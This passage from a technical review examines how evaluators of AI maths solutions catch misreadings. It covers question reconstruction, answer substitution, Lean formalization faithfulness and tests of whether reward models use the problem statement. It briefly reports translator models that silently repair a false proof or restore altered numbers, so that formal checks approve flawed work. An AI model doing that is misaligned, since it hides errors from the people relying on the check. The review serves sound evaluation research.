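The method of comparison turned out to matter a great deal. ChatGPT's results with parts of the comparison removed were:

| Version | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
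| No check | 79.0 | 51.3 | 76.7 |
| RCoT | 82.0 | 55.5 | 79.6 |
| Without comparing the questions | 80.9 | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Without comparing the conditions | 80.1 | 53.5 | 78.1 |
| One direct comparison of the two problems | 74.2 | 49.6 | 76.1 |

When ChatGPT compared the original problem directly with the one it had rebuilt from a solution, without splitting them into conditions, it did worse than with no check at all. In the paper's example, ChatGPT worked from a wrong solution to the problem about Rebecca's eggs and rebuilt a problem about grouping all the items in threes. It judged that the two problems asked essentially the same thing when it compared them directly, but noticed that only the eggs were to be grouped in the original when it compared them condition by condition.

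The last row also shows some false alarms. RCoT changes only the solutions it flags, so for accuracy on GSM8K to fall from 79.0% to 74.2%, the direct comparison must have flagged correct solutions and the revisions must have made them wrong. This happened on at least 4.8% of problems.

For an evaluator, the most useful result is how often RCoT found the actual mistake. Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by hand:

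| Error | Number | Found by RCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread question | 8 | 5 |
| Other, such as wrong calculations | 55 | 0 |

RCoT found 26 of the 45 misreadings (58%) and none of the other errors. The derivation predicts this, because a solution with an arithmetic slip can still address the right problem, so the rebuilt problem matches the original. Evaluators therefore need to check both the reading and the steps. But the numbers are small, and the 5 out of 6 for overlooked conditions could easily be luck.

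Xue and colleagues don't report how often the full method flagged correct solutions, which anyone using it as an evaluator would need to know. A rough calculation suggests that either some revisions failed or some false alarms turned correct solutions into wrong ones. ChatGPT got 21 of every 100 GSM8K problems wrong. If its errors there had the same mix as in the sample of 100, RCoT would have found the misreading in five or six of the 21, but accuracy rose by only three points.

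Some revisions failed. One problem describes a series of 11 books and 17 movies and asks how many more movies you watched than books you read, if you read 7 of the books and watched 21 of the movies. ChatGPT reasoned that nobody could watch 21 movies out of 17, changed the 21 to 17 and answered 10, when the expected answer is 14. RCoT flagged a mismatch, but ChatGPT answered 10 again. RCoT would still have succeeded as an evaluator here, because an evaluator only had to reject the solution.

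When people wrote the feedback instead, ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K reached 94.6%, or 86.3% with the explanations removed. Finding misreadings was therefore worth far more than the three points RCoT gained, at least for the ChatGPT of 2023.

### Working backwards on newer models

Question reconstruction seems to have had little testing on current models, which probably misread fewer problems and compare texts better than earlier models. *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest recent method, which looks for information missing from the problem itself. A model starts from the question, lists what it would need to know to answer it, and checks whether the problem supplies each item.

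This raised GPT-5's accuracy at judging whether a problem was complete from 93.3% to 96.2% on problems based on GSM8K, and from 81.2% to 90.1% on problems based on MATH. The percentages are consistent with sets of 105 and 101 problems, which would make the gains 3 and 9 problems.

An evaluator could use the same procedure to check a solution. To find how many more pens Maya needs, it has to know how many she has now, which depends on how many she bought and how many she gave away. If the evaluator worked this out from the question before seeing the solution, its list would include the 18 pens, and it could then check that the solution used them. Liu and colleagues did not test this use.

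### Putting the answer back into the problem

A check that takes less computation, which the verifier in *ODSA* also uses, is to put the answer back into the problem and see whether it fits all the conditions. This catches the error in JACKET, since $0.80 \times 96 = 76.80$, not 80. Xue and colleagues cite an earlier method of this kind, Self-Verification, which swaps the answer with one of the conditions. They object that it can only accept or reject an answer, whereas RCoT also identifies what the solver misread.

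Substituting the answer back into the problem doesn't reliably catch a solution that answers the wrong question. In PENS, the solver's 7 is a number of bags. Seven bags of 6 hold 42 pens, which is how many Maya has left after giving away 18 of her 60, so the answer fits every condition. It fails only if the checker treats the 7 as extra pens, as the question requires. The checker will approve the answer if it takes the meaning of the 7 from the solution. If it takes the meaning from the question instead, it has already done the comparison that question reconstruction is meant to provide.

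### Answers that are true but incomplete

An incomplete answer can pass this test. Yin describes a problem that asks for the values of $a$ that give a function a certain maximum. The correct values are 0 and 2, but the system answered only 2. Substituting 2 confirmed that it works but could not show that 0 was missing.

Let $P(x)$ mean that $x$ satisfies the problem's conditions, and let $C$ be the set of values in the answer. A complete and correct answer has to meet two requirements:

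$$\text{correct: } P(c) \text{ for every } c \in C \qquad\qquad \text{complete: if } P(x), \text{ then } x \in C$$

Substitution tests only whether the given values work, not whether any are missing. Testing more values reveals a missing one only if it is among those tested. On a set of 20 problems, Yin's checker wrongly passed three answers when it tested a sample of values, because each sample left out the values that would have exposed the error.

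Question reconstruction may not help either. A solver who divides $x^2+x=0$ by $x$ and answers $-1$ has lost the root 0 through faulty algebra, not by misreading the problem. A model reconstructing the problem from that solution would probably produce the same equation, which would match the original. Reconstruction is more likely to work when the solver read "find all values" as "find a value", provided the solution shows that reading.

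Yin's remedy is to have a symbolic solver compute the full set of solutions and compare it with the answer. This catches the missing 0, but it works only for problems the solver can solve completely, such as polynomial equations up to the fourth degree. The check also needs the right equation. A misreading of JACKET leads to $p - 0.20 \times 80 = 80$, whose only solution is 96, so an answer of 96 passes the check even though it is wrong for the problem.

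Yin's system caught missed values, but with its checks it solved 13 to 16 of the 20 problems in each of three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 every time.

### Correct proofs of unintended problems

Research mathematics offers clearer examples of valid reasoning about the wrong problem, because experts examine each solution closely. Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Some of the problem statements there are vague or incomplete.

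Erdős problem 728 asks how large $a+b-n$ can be if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. Taken literally, the question has a trivial answer. If $b=n$, then $a+b-n=a$ and the two products are equal, so $a+b-n$ can be as large as one likes. Erdős presumably meant to exclude such cases, but the statement on the website didn't make clear how.

An appendix to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that on 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof of one version of the problem. GPT-5.2 Pro had devised the proof, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had written it in the proof-checking language Lean. Participants in the website's forum worked out which version Erdős had probably intended and concluded that Barreto had only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the intended version, and by 6 January Aristotle had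 produced a formal proof of it. According to Sothanaphan, this was the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully solved by AI on its own.

The first proof had no error for a step checker to find. People saw its shortcoming only when they compared what it proved with what Erdős wanted to know.

A larger study shows how often this can happen. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that examines solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and it passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Human mathematicians then graded the 212:

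| Grade | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended version of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Ambiguous | 12 |

Of the 63 solutions with correct mathematics, 50 addressed a version of the problem that Erdős didn't intend, often a trivial one. The verifier passed 187 solutions that didn't settle the intended problem, and more than a quarter of those failed only because they misread it.

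These proportions probably don't apply to ordinary problems. The intended versions had been open for years, while many of the unintended ones were easy, so an agent that tried them all was bound to succeed more often on the unintended ones. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include both new solutions and ones from the existing literature. In the latest version of the study, 9 of the 13 problems already had published solutions. Aletheia identified the published solution for five of those nine and apparently worked out its own for the other four.

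Not all 50 were Aletheia's fault. Most arose because a technical term had several accepted meanings and Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia the website's definitions. Others came from errors in the website's statements or in Erdős's own writing. Problem 75, for example, asks for an infinite graph (a network of points and links) that needs uncountably many colours to give linked points different colours, but whose finite parts all contain large sets of unlinked points. The intended problem also limits how many points the graph may have. Erdős left this limit out of a 1995 paper, and the website copied his statement. Without the limit, more graphs qualify, so the problem is easier.

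Question reconstruction could catch a solver who used the wrong definition, if the right one were available for comparison. It couldn't have caught the error in problem 75, because Aletheia's solution matched the problem as written. Only someone who knew what Erdős had in mind could tell that the statement was wrong. Feng and colleagues found that checking whether solutions addressed the intended problem, and whether they were already in the literature, took longer than anything else in the project.

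### When a problem has no single right reading

These cases suggest the objection that if even experts have to debate what a problem means, there may be no correct reading for an evaluator to check a solution against.

That is true of some problems, but not of JACKET or PENS. Nobody could reasonably take "how many more pens" to mean "how many bags". Even loose wording often has a best reading. In one of the RCoT examples, Rose picks 18 flowers of four kinds and "drops 1 of each" on the way to the vase. The solution takes this to mean one petal from every flower and gets 83 petals. The words alone might allow that, but Rose is carrying flowers and puts the rest in the vase, so she must have dropped one flower of each kind. That leaves 79 petals.

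When a problem is ambiguous, an evaluator can still report which reading the solution uses. The forum participants did much the same for problem 728 when they saw that Barreto's first proof answered one version and left another open, which didn't require a single correct reading. A rebuilt problem is more useful here than a score, because whoever posed the original can read it and decide whether it is what they meant.

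People also disagree about whether a proof is valid, but nobody concludes that checking proofs is pointless. Five mathematicians graded one of Aletheia's solutions, which appealed to "standard comparison theorems" at an important point. Four accepted the solution and one thought it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

Feng and colleagues' grading scheme suggests a practical design in which evaluators give separate verdicts on whether the reasoning is valid and whether the problem was read correctly. PENS would then count as valid reasoning about a different question. A developer choosing between solutions would reject it, but a developer training a solver could penalise the misreading without penalising the three good calculations. The two verdicts also need different tools. In an online exchange with Asher (Myers and Asher, 2026), Joseph Myers noted that having AI systems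 formalise their own proofs could help separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones, but would help less in showing whether the results were interesting.

Another option is to settle how the problem should be read before anyone tries to solve it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and requires AI systems to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, scored 3%. If the formal statement is fixed in advance, a solver can't succeed by proving an easier version unless whoever wrote the statement misread the problem.

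## Formal proof checking and the translation of the problem

Once a problem has a formal statement, a computer can check the solution, and some researchers think evaluators should rely on such checks wherever they can. A PRM's score and a critic's verdict are learned guesses about whether a step follows. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules. This removes doubt about each inference, but the translation may still change the meaning of the original problem or solution.

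### JACKET in Lean

Lean is the proof assistant used in most of this research. A user writes a theorem in Lean's language and then a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference obeys the rules. Most proofs draw on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that people have already written in Lean. Here are three theorems that a translator might produce from JACKET:

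```lean
theorem jacket_sum : (80 : ℚ) + 16 = 96 := by norm_num

theorem jacket_misread (p : ℚ) (h : p - 1/5 * 80 = 80) : p = 96 := by linarith

theorem jacket_faithful (p : ℚ) (h : p - 1/5 * p = 80) : p = 100 := by linarith
```

In the last two, the brackets introduce the original price $p$ and a condition on it. The claim comes just before the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Lean accepts all three theorems. The first certifies a line of the solution, with no reference to prices. The second certifies the wrong answer because its condition contains the solver's misreading. Only the third is a faithful formalization, a translation with the same meaning as the original problem.

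Suppose the translator had combined the correct condition, `p - 1/5 * p = 80`, with the solver's answer, `p = 96`. That theorem is false, so it has no proof, and Lean could not certify the answer. Whether Lean exposes the misreading or confirms it therefore depends on the translation.

### Lean as a step checker

In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate each step of a solution into a Lean theorem, with the earlier results as conditions and the new result as the claim. Another model then tried up to 16 times to prove the theorem. Each step ended in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. They used a tiny neural network to turn the sequence of states into a score, which they combined with the score from a process reward model (PRM). Choosing among five Llama 3.1 solutions by the combined score gave a correct answer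 on 60.0% of MATH problems, compared with 58.1% for the best PRM alone. On GSM8K's word problems, the figures were 90.8% and 90.2%.

The neural network receives only the four states, not the question. If GPT-4o translated the two lines of JACKET as bare equations, both would be marked as proved, just like two lines of a correct solution. A failed proof is also hard to interpret, since the step or the translation may be wrong, or the prover may be too weak.

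*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean only to label training data. A model writes a proof in which each sentence has a matching piece of Lean code, and Lean finds the first piece that fails. A second model then judges whether the error is in the mathematics or only in the code. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human labellers. A small critic trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K. On ProcessBench, however, the PRM800K critic did better, with an F1 of 83.0 against 74.9.

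The labels are also noisier than one might expect from a proof assistant. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model review 30 rejected steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, and in each class it judged 13 of the 30 sound. Most of these were probably correct steps with faulty Lean code. The theorems came from existing formal collections, so a proof of some other theorem would fail in Lean and get a negative label. This helps catch misreadings, but no error class covers them specifically, so it is unclear how many the data contains.

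### How a translation changes the meaning

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate the problem with the extreme value theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and contains its boundary points.) They give three Lean versions, here in ordinary notation, for a continuous function $f$ on a compact set $K$:

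| Version | Extra condition | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | $K$ is not empty | $\exists x \in K\ \forall y \in K:\ f(y) \le f(x)$ | the intended theorem |
| Dropped hypothesis | none | $\exists x \in K\ \forall y \in K:\ f(y) \le f(x)$ | false when $K$ is empty |
| Reversed quantifier | $K$ is not empty | $\forall y \in K\ \exists x \in K:\ f(y) \le f(x)$ | true of any function |

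The faithful claim is that a single point $x$ is at least as good as every other point. The last row reverses the quantifiers, so $x$ may depend on $y$ and one can choose $x = y$. Lean accepts all three statements as well-formed. Dropping the hypothesis does less harm because it makes the theorem false, so nobody can prove it. Reversing the quantifiers is more dangerous because the resulting statement is easy to prove, and the proof looks like success.

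The version that drops the hypothesis is the more literal translation, since the English sentence doesn't include the condition that $K$ is nonempty. Mathematicians assume this condition, and a translator has to add it.

Lean's conventions can also make a claim trivial. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines $n$ as the smallest natural number for which $x_1 + x_2 = n$ has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such number, because $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ is always a solution. But the Lean function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets $n$ to 0, and Lean accepts a theorem about $1/(n+1)$ even though no number satisfies the original definition of $n$.

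Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether a text has a faithful translation, because deciding whether an object exists can be arbitrarily hard. This limit applies to mathematical texts in general and does not prevent JACKET from being translated.

Ordinary drift in meaning is a more practical concern. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that a leading translation model changed the meaning in 19% of its formalizations of graduate-level analysis. The rate may well be lower for school word problems, since they rarely involve nested quantifiers or abstract definitions.

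Trying to prove the translation is a poor way to detect drift. Mohammad and Sheikh compared detection methods on a benchmark made mostly by altering correct translations according to fixed rules, with each method set to wrongly flag about 3% of faithful translations. Treating unprovable statements as drifted caught 41.2% of the drifted translations, while asking a language model to compare the two versions caught 63.3%.

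Their own method caught 89.6%. In it, a model lists statements that should or shouldn't follow from the original problem, and Lean tests whether they follow from the translation. For JACKET, one such statement might be that the price fell by 20 dollars, which follows from `jacket_faithful`'s condition but not from `jacket_misread`'s. But if the model misread the problem the same way the solver did, it would list a fall of 16 dollars instead, and the misread translation would pass.

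### Checking the meaning before using the proof

*Magenta*, a system from Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), adds a language model that compares the Lean statement with the problem before any proof attempt. The Lean statement includes the solver's answer, so the system can certify a wrong answer only if the translation is unfaithful. On 30 problems from a 2026 American school competition, the system certified 19 answers with this check, all of them right, and 11 without it, five of them wrong. Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate" because a language model decides whether the statement matches the problem.

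*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to individual steps. The system splits a solution into single inferences, tracking the known facts and the current goal. It then selects the most suspicious inferences and writes each as a claim to check. A model translates the claim into Lean, and a second check compares the meaning of the two versions. The system tries to prove the claim or its opposite only if the translation passes. If it can prove neither within the time limit, it treats the result as inconclusive, not as evidence of an error.

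The check on meaning produces a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{conditions}} \times S_{\text{conclusion}}} \times S_{\text{overall}}$$

The first two terms measure how well the translation preserves each condition and each part of the conclusion. The last is the average of five marks. Suppose the claim is that the discount $d$ was 16 dollars. A faithful translation has the conditions $p - d = 80$ and $d = p/5$, which Lean can use to refute the claim, since they give $d = 20$. An unfaithful one has $d = 80/5$ as its second condition, which makes the claim provable. The unfaithful version might get these marks (the numbers are invented):

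| Aspect | What the check compares | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Step | whether it tests the same inference | 1 |
| Objects | whether the quantities are the same | 0.25 |
| Direction | whether implications and quantifiers run the same way | 1 |
| Roles | whether conditions are still conditions and claims still claims | 1 |
| Form | whether it is a real mathematical statement and not a trivial one | 1 |

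The average is 0.85. If the two conditions get 1 and 0.25 and the conclusion gets 1, then $S = \sqrt{0.625 \times 1} \times 0.85 \approx 0.67$. The system rejects any translation with a low mark for direction, roles or the conclusion, whatever its total. Here the error is in a condition, so the system can reject this translation only for a low total.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on expert-checked proofs, and counted a judgment as right only if it accepted a correct proof or found the exact first error in a wrong one. With GPT-5.4, the system raised accuracy over direct judging from 72.3% to 81.4% on 350 olympiad-style problems, and from 75.0% to 84.5% on 200 university problems. When they relaxed the check on meaning, olympiad accuracy fell to 70.9%, slightly below direct judging. Lean's results therefore helped only when the system filtered out unfaithful translations.

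FaithSieve did better than direct judging because it located errors more accurately and rejected fewer correct proofs (14 instead of 33 on the olympiad set). It didn't approve fewer wrong proofs. On the olympiad set, both methods approved 8 of the 197 wrong proofs, and on the university set, FaithSieve approved 6 of 70 while direct judging approved 4. For a developer worried about false positives, these results are much less encouraging than the headline accuracy.

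The check on meaning also accepts many unfaithful translations. Experts judged 115 of 135 Lean statements faithful. The check had accepted 105 of those, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Five of the 13 had added or strengthened an assumption, the kind of mistake closest to the error in JACKET.

FaithSieve skips the formal check for claims that contain only numbers and sends them to an ordinary calculator, so it would approve $0.20 \times 80 = 16$ if it extracted the line as a bare equation. It could then catch the misreading only if a language model detected it while reviewing the step.

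FaithSieve used about 137 times as many tokens per problem as one direct judgment. On another set of 200 problems, with a smaller model, Wang and colleagues compared it with a vote over 241 direct judgments, which used a similar number of tokens. The vote was right 51.0% of the time and FaithSieve 61.0%.

### When the translator corrects the solution

A translator can translate a problem well and its written solution badly, because these are separate tasks. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The theorem is that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0$ whenever $x \geq -1$. The written proof factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x = 0$ the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. The model instead wrote a proof with the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. An evaluator that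 relied on Lean's acceptance to judge the written proof would have approved it despite the error.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested how often Lean translations keep a change made to one number, symbol or step in a problem or its written proof. For example, a proof might derive $2x = 14$ from $2x + 3 = 17$. If they changed the 14 to 16, a faithful translation would contain the 16, and Lean could then reject the step. A translator that restored the 14 would hide the error.

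Gui and colleagues tested seven models. The table shows how often two of them kept a changed number in competition problems, leaving out translations that contained neither the changed number nor the original:

| Translator | Change in the written proof | Change in the problem |
|---|---|---|
| ProofBridge, built for this task | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 22.8% |

All seven models kept changes to the problem in their translations more often than changes to the proof. But Gemini usually restored the original number even when the change was in the problem, so it translated a different problem from the one it was given. These are well-known problems, so Gemini may have reproduced the original from its training data. The prompts also asked for Lean code that compiles, which favors translations that repair false steps.

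Because of this tendency, a formal check could approve work that a careful reader would reject. If a solver wrote $0.20 \times 80 = 16$ in JACKET but still answered 100, a translator could replace the bad line with $0.20 \times 100 = 20$ and produce a valid proof. It couldn't produce a valid proof for an answer of 96 this way if the formal statement had the right condition.

OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows the same separation in research mathematics. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that solutions of the equations can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two proofs differ in places. In one lemma, the paper controls $m$ derivatives of a function by using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean results need $m+5$. The Lean version is weaker because it sums a different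 series. The two proofs also use different arguments to bound a term involving pressure, and they get different bounds.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. The Lean proof establishes the theorem it states, and the kernel has checked that the Lean versions of the lemmas are enough to prove it. But the Lean proof doesn't certify the written argument, including the paper's stronger bound with $m+4$ derivatives. Bastounis and colleagues say mathematicians still need to check the written argument as they would any other proof, though they don't claim it is wrong.

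### Is it enough to read the final statement?

These worries matter less when the aim is to know whether a theorem is true or an answer is right, because a person then needs to read only the final Lean statement. The kernel has checked everything else. Bastounis and colleagues cite Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines, though the statement of the theorem fits on one. For JACKET, a reader only has to compare `p - 1/5 * p = 80` and the claim about `p` with the problem.

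However, the reader must understand the definitions in the statement, because one of them may contain an unnoticed default value or altered concept. The checking software must also confirm that the proof is complete and proves that exact statement. Magenta does this with a program that rejects gaps, new axioms and any change to the accepted statement. The reader also has to know which problem was intended, which was the difficulty with some of the Erdős problems.

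Reading every statement becomes impractical when there are thousands. In 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations, relying mainly on other models to check their meaning. Meta said the translation covered 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy examined that book and could not find any translated statement without a fatal error. Bastounis and colleagues recount similar reports from other readers.

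Reading the final statement is also not enough when an evaluator has to score the written steps. A developer choosing between answers to JACKET could safely accept 100 because of `jacket_faithful`, even if the solver had reached it by luck. But the proof would be just as valid if every step the solver wrote were wrong, so a developer could not use it to reward those steps when training the solver.

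## Whether evaluators use the problem statement

A developer who wants to score written steps still needs a PRM or a critic, and either can receive the question as input but make little use of it.

Researchers can test whether an evaluator uses the problem statement by changing the question, keeping the solution the same and seeing whether the score changes. The results so far come mostly from small PRMs, which do respond to the question but can often choose among solutions almost as well without it. It is less clear whether they respond to what the question asks or mainly to the numbers in it.

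### Removing, replacing and renumbering the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four evaluators on problems ranging from GSM8K to olympiad questions. Two were PRMs from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two were built on Llama 3.1 8B. One was a PRM, and the other was an outcome model trained only on whether final answers were right.

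They either removed the question, swapped it for one from another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. If they had used PENS, the same solution would have appeared with no question, with the question about the jacket, or with a question in which Maya buys 9 boxes of 14 pens. For comparison, they also removed parts of the solution and left the question unchanged.

The paper used the smallest PRM to score 32 solutions to each question before and after each change. Removing the question generally moved the scores least. Substituting another problem's question moved them moderately, and changing numbers moved them most, especially on GSM8K. The paper shows these effects only in charts, and it measures the absolute change, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 counts the same as a fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

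Xu and colleagues then used the evaluators for best-of-N selection. These are the average percentages of right answers on four sets of problems:

| Evaluator | N | No selection | With the question | Question removed | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama outcome model | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
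| Llama PRM | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

(The paper prints 64.7 for the larger Skywork PRM with another problem's question, but the four scores average 64.5.)

Removing the question lowered accuracy with the smallest PRM by only 0.4 points, but using that PRM to choose among 16 solutions had raised accuracy by only 2.1 points in the first place. The drop was also unstable, at 0.9 points with four candidates and 0.2 with eight.

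The Llama evaluators are more informative because selecting solutions with them improved accuracy much more. On GSM8K, accuracy was 54.0% without selection, 74.7% with the outcome model and 69.1% with the PRM. Removing the question lowered the last two figures to 68.6% and 64.6%, so each evaluator lost about 30% of its gain. GSM8K has more than a thousand test problems, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. These evaluators therefore did use the question on the word problems most like JACKET and PENS.

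Giving the evaluators another problem's question worsened their choices more than giving them no question. With the wrong question, the Llama evaluators chose slightly worse solutions than a solver would have produced without selection. An evaluator that ignored the question would have chosen the same solutions as it did with the correct one.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models "prioritize structural consistency over causal correctness" and that the role of understanding the problem is overstated. The first claim is reasonable if "consistency" includes consistency with the question. The evidence for the second comes mainly from removing the question, which is a weak test.

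### Why removing the question shows so little

Solutions often restate the problem. If a solution begins "Maya has 60 pens and gives away 18", the evaluator can learn much of the problem from it even without the problem statement. Deleting the statement therefore removes little information if the solver read it correctly, but if the solver misread it, the deletion removes the only text that could expose the mistake. The average effect of the deletion across both kinds of solution mostly reflects whichever kind is more common.

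An evaluator can also reject many wrong solutions without being given the question. Suppose a solver writes 16 solutions to JACKET, of which ten are right, four contain arithmetic slips and two answer 96 (the numbers are invented). A random choice is right 62.5% of the time, and a perfect evaluator always picks a right solution. Without the question, the same evaluator could still rule out the four slips, choose at random from the other twelve and be right 83% of the time. It would keep more than half of its advantage over random choice, even though it uses the question perfectly when given it.

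Best-of-N selection can hide a large effect, too. If removing the question lowered the scores of all 16 solutions by 0.2, the solution with the highest score would still win. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, make this point about reward models in general. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

for some amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, then $r$ and $r'$ always choose the same response to any one prompt. They can disagree when a developer compares responses to different prompts, for example to decide which solutions to keep as training data.

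The prompt mattered a good deal for such comparisons in their own experiments, which used general requests rather than mathematics. With the real prompts, the correlation between each prompt's average score and its average human rating for helpfulness was 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the reward model. When they replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

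### Removing the words from the solution

An older experiment changed the solution instead. In problems like *JACKET*, the words in a step often state what a number stands for, so an evaluator that does equally well without those words may not be checking what each number means.

*What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides each step into a plan and an equation. One copy of Llama 3 8B wrote the plan in words, without calculating, and another carried it out. For JACKET, the plan might be "find 20% of the price to get the discount", and the equation would be $0.20 \times 80 = 16$.

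For training data, they used rollouts to find pairs of steps in which one led to the right answer much more often than the other. They trained scorers on different parts of these steps, starting from either DeepSeekMath 7B or Qwen2 7B. The solver then proposed five versions of each next step, and the search kept the one with the highest score. These are the percentages of right answers on GSM8K:

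| What the scorer received | DeepSeekMath scorer | Qwen2 scorer |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 78.47 | 78.47 |
| All plans and equations so far | 86.20 | 82.94 |
| All equations, without the plans | 85.82 | 83.78 |
| Only the latest equation | 82.11 | 81.65 |
| All earlier steps and the next plan, before its equation | 79.38 | 81.73 |

Removing the plans made no significant difference with either scorer. Ma and colleagues conclude that these models have an affinity for mathematical expressions and have trouble judging logic written in words.

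The paper doesn't make clear whether the equations-only scorer still had the question, which matters a great deal for misreadings. If it did, the scorer could have compared $0.20 \times 80$ with "after a 20% discount". The experiment would then show that an evaluator can do without the solver's commentary, which is a much weaker finding than that it can do without the problem. If the scorer didn't have the question, the experiment has the same weaknesses as the tests that removed the question. In either case, a search can improve a great deal by avoiding bad calculations, and the scorer that received only the latest equation achieved nearly half of the full gain with DeepSeekMath.

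The scorer of verbal plans comes closer to testing for misreadings, because the misreading in JACKET already appears in the plan. With DeepSeekMath, this scorer raised accuracy by only 0.91 points, so it seems to have distinguished poorly between good and bad plans. But the Qwen2 version gained 3.26 points, about as much as the scorer that received the latest equation. The plan scorer was also at a disadvantage because it had to choose before the solver calculated anything, so it couldn't reject wrong calculations. These results suggest that plans are hard to judge, but they don't establish that evaluators can't judge them.

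### Changed numbers and unrelated questions

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran similar tests on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and on the Qwen PRM that PRISM later retrained. They took solutions from ProcessBench and had GPT-4o alter either the solution or the question. Some changes, such as rewording or lengthening a step, shouldn't affect the score, while others, such as pairing the solution with an unrelated question, should lower it sharply.

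The table gives the average change on a scale from 0 to 1. A solution's score was its lowest step score for the Qwen PRM and its last step score for the Skywork PRM.

| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Words reordered within steps | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
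| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Both PRMs were almost indifferent to style, so small differences in wording are unlikely to explain the larger changes.

The results for unrelated questions are harder to interpret because the paper reports them inconsistently. In the text and charts, Skywork's scores mostly fall by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly move. But in the averages, Skywork's scores fall by only 0.20, less than Qwen's 0.32.

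The two accounts could both be roughly right for Qwen, but they can't both be right for Skywork. If 60% of Qwen's scores stayed the same and 40% fell by 0.8, the average change would be −0.32, but the most common change would be zero. For Skywork, the paper gives an average change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of the scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more. Skywork's averages and standard deviations are also identical for a removed question and an unrelated one, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

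ProcessBench also contains many wrong solutions, and if a solution already scores 0.1, its score can't fall by 0.8. Tiwari and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such solutions. If they kept them, the averages understate how strongly the PRMs penalise a mismatch when they would otherwise approve the solution. We can safely conclude only that both PRMs sometimes, but not always, lower the score of a solution to a different problem. It isn't clear which does so more reliably.

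The results for changed numbers are more consistent. In one of the paper's examples, Jeff's work is 3 miles away and he walks there and back 5 times a week. The altered question changes these numbers to 8 and 7, while the solution still uses 3 and 5. On average, changes like this lowered Qwen's scores by 0.85, far more than replacing the question with a different one, such as one about the length of a rope. For their smallest Skywork PRM, Xu and colleagues also found that changing the numbers lowered scores more than replacing the question.

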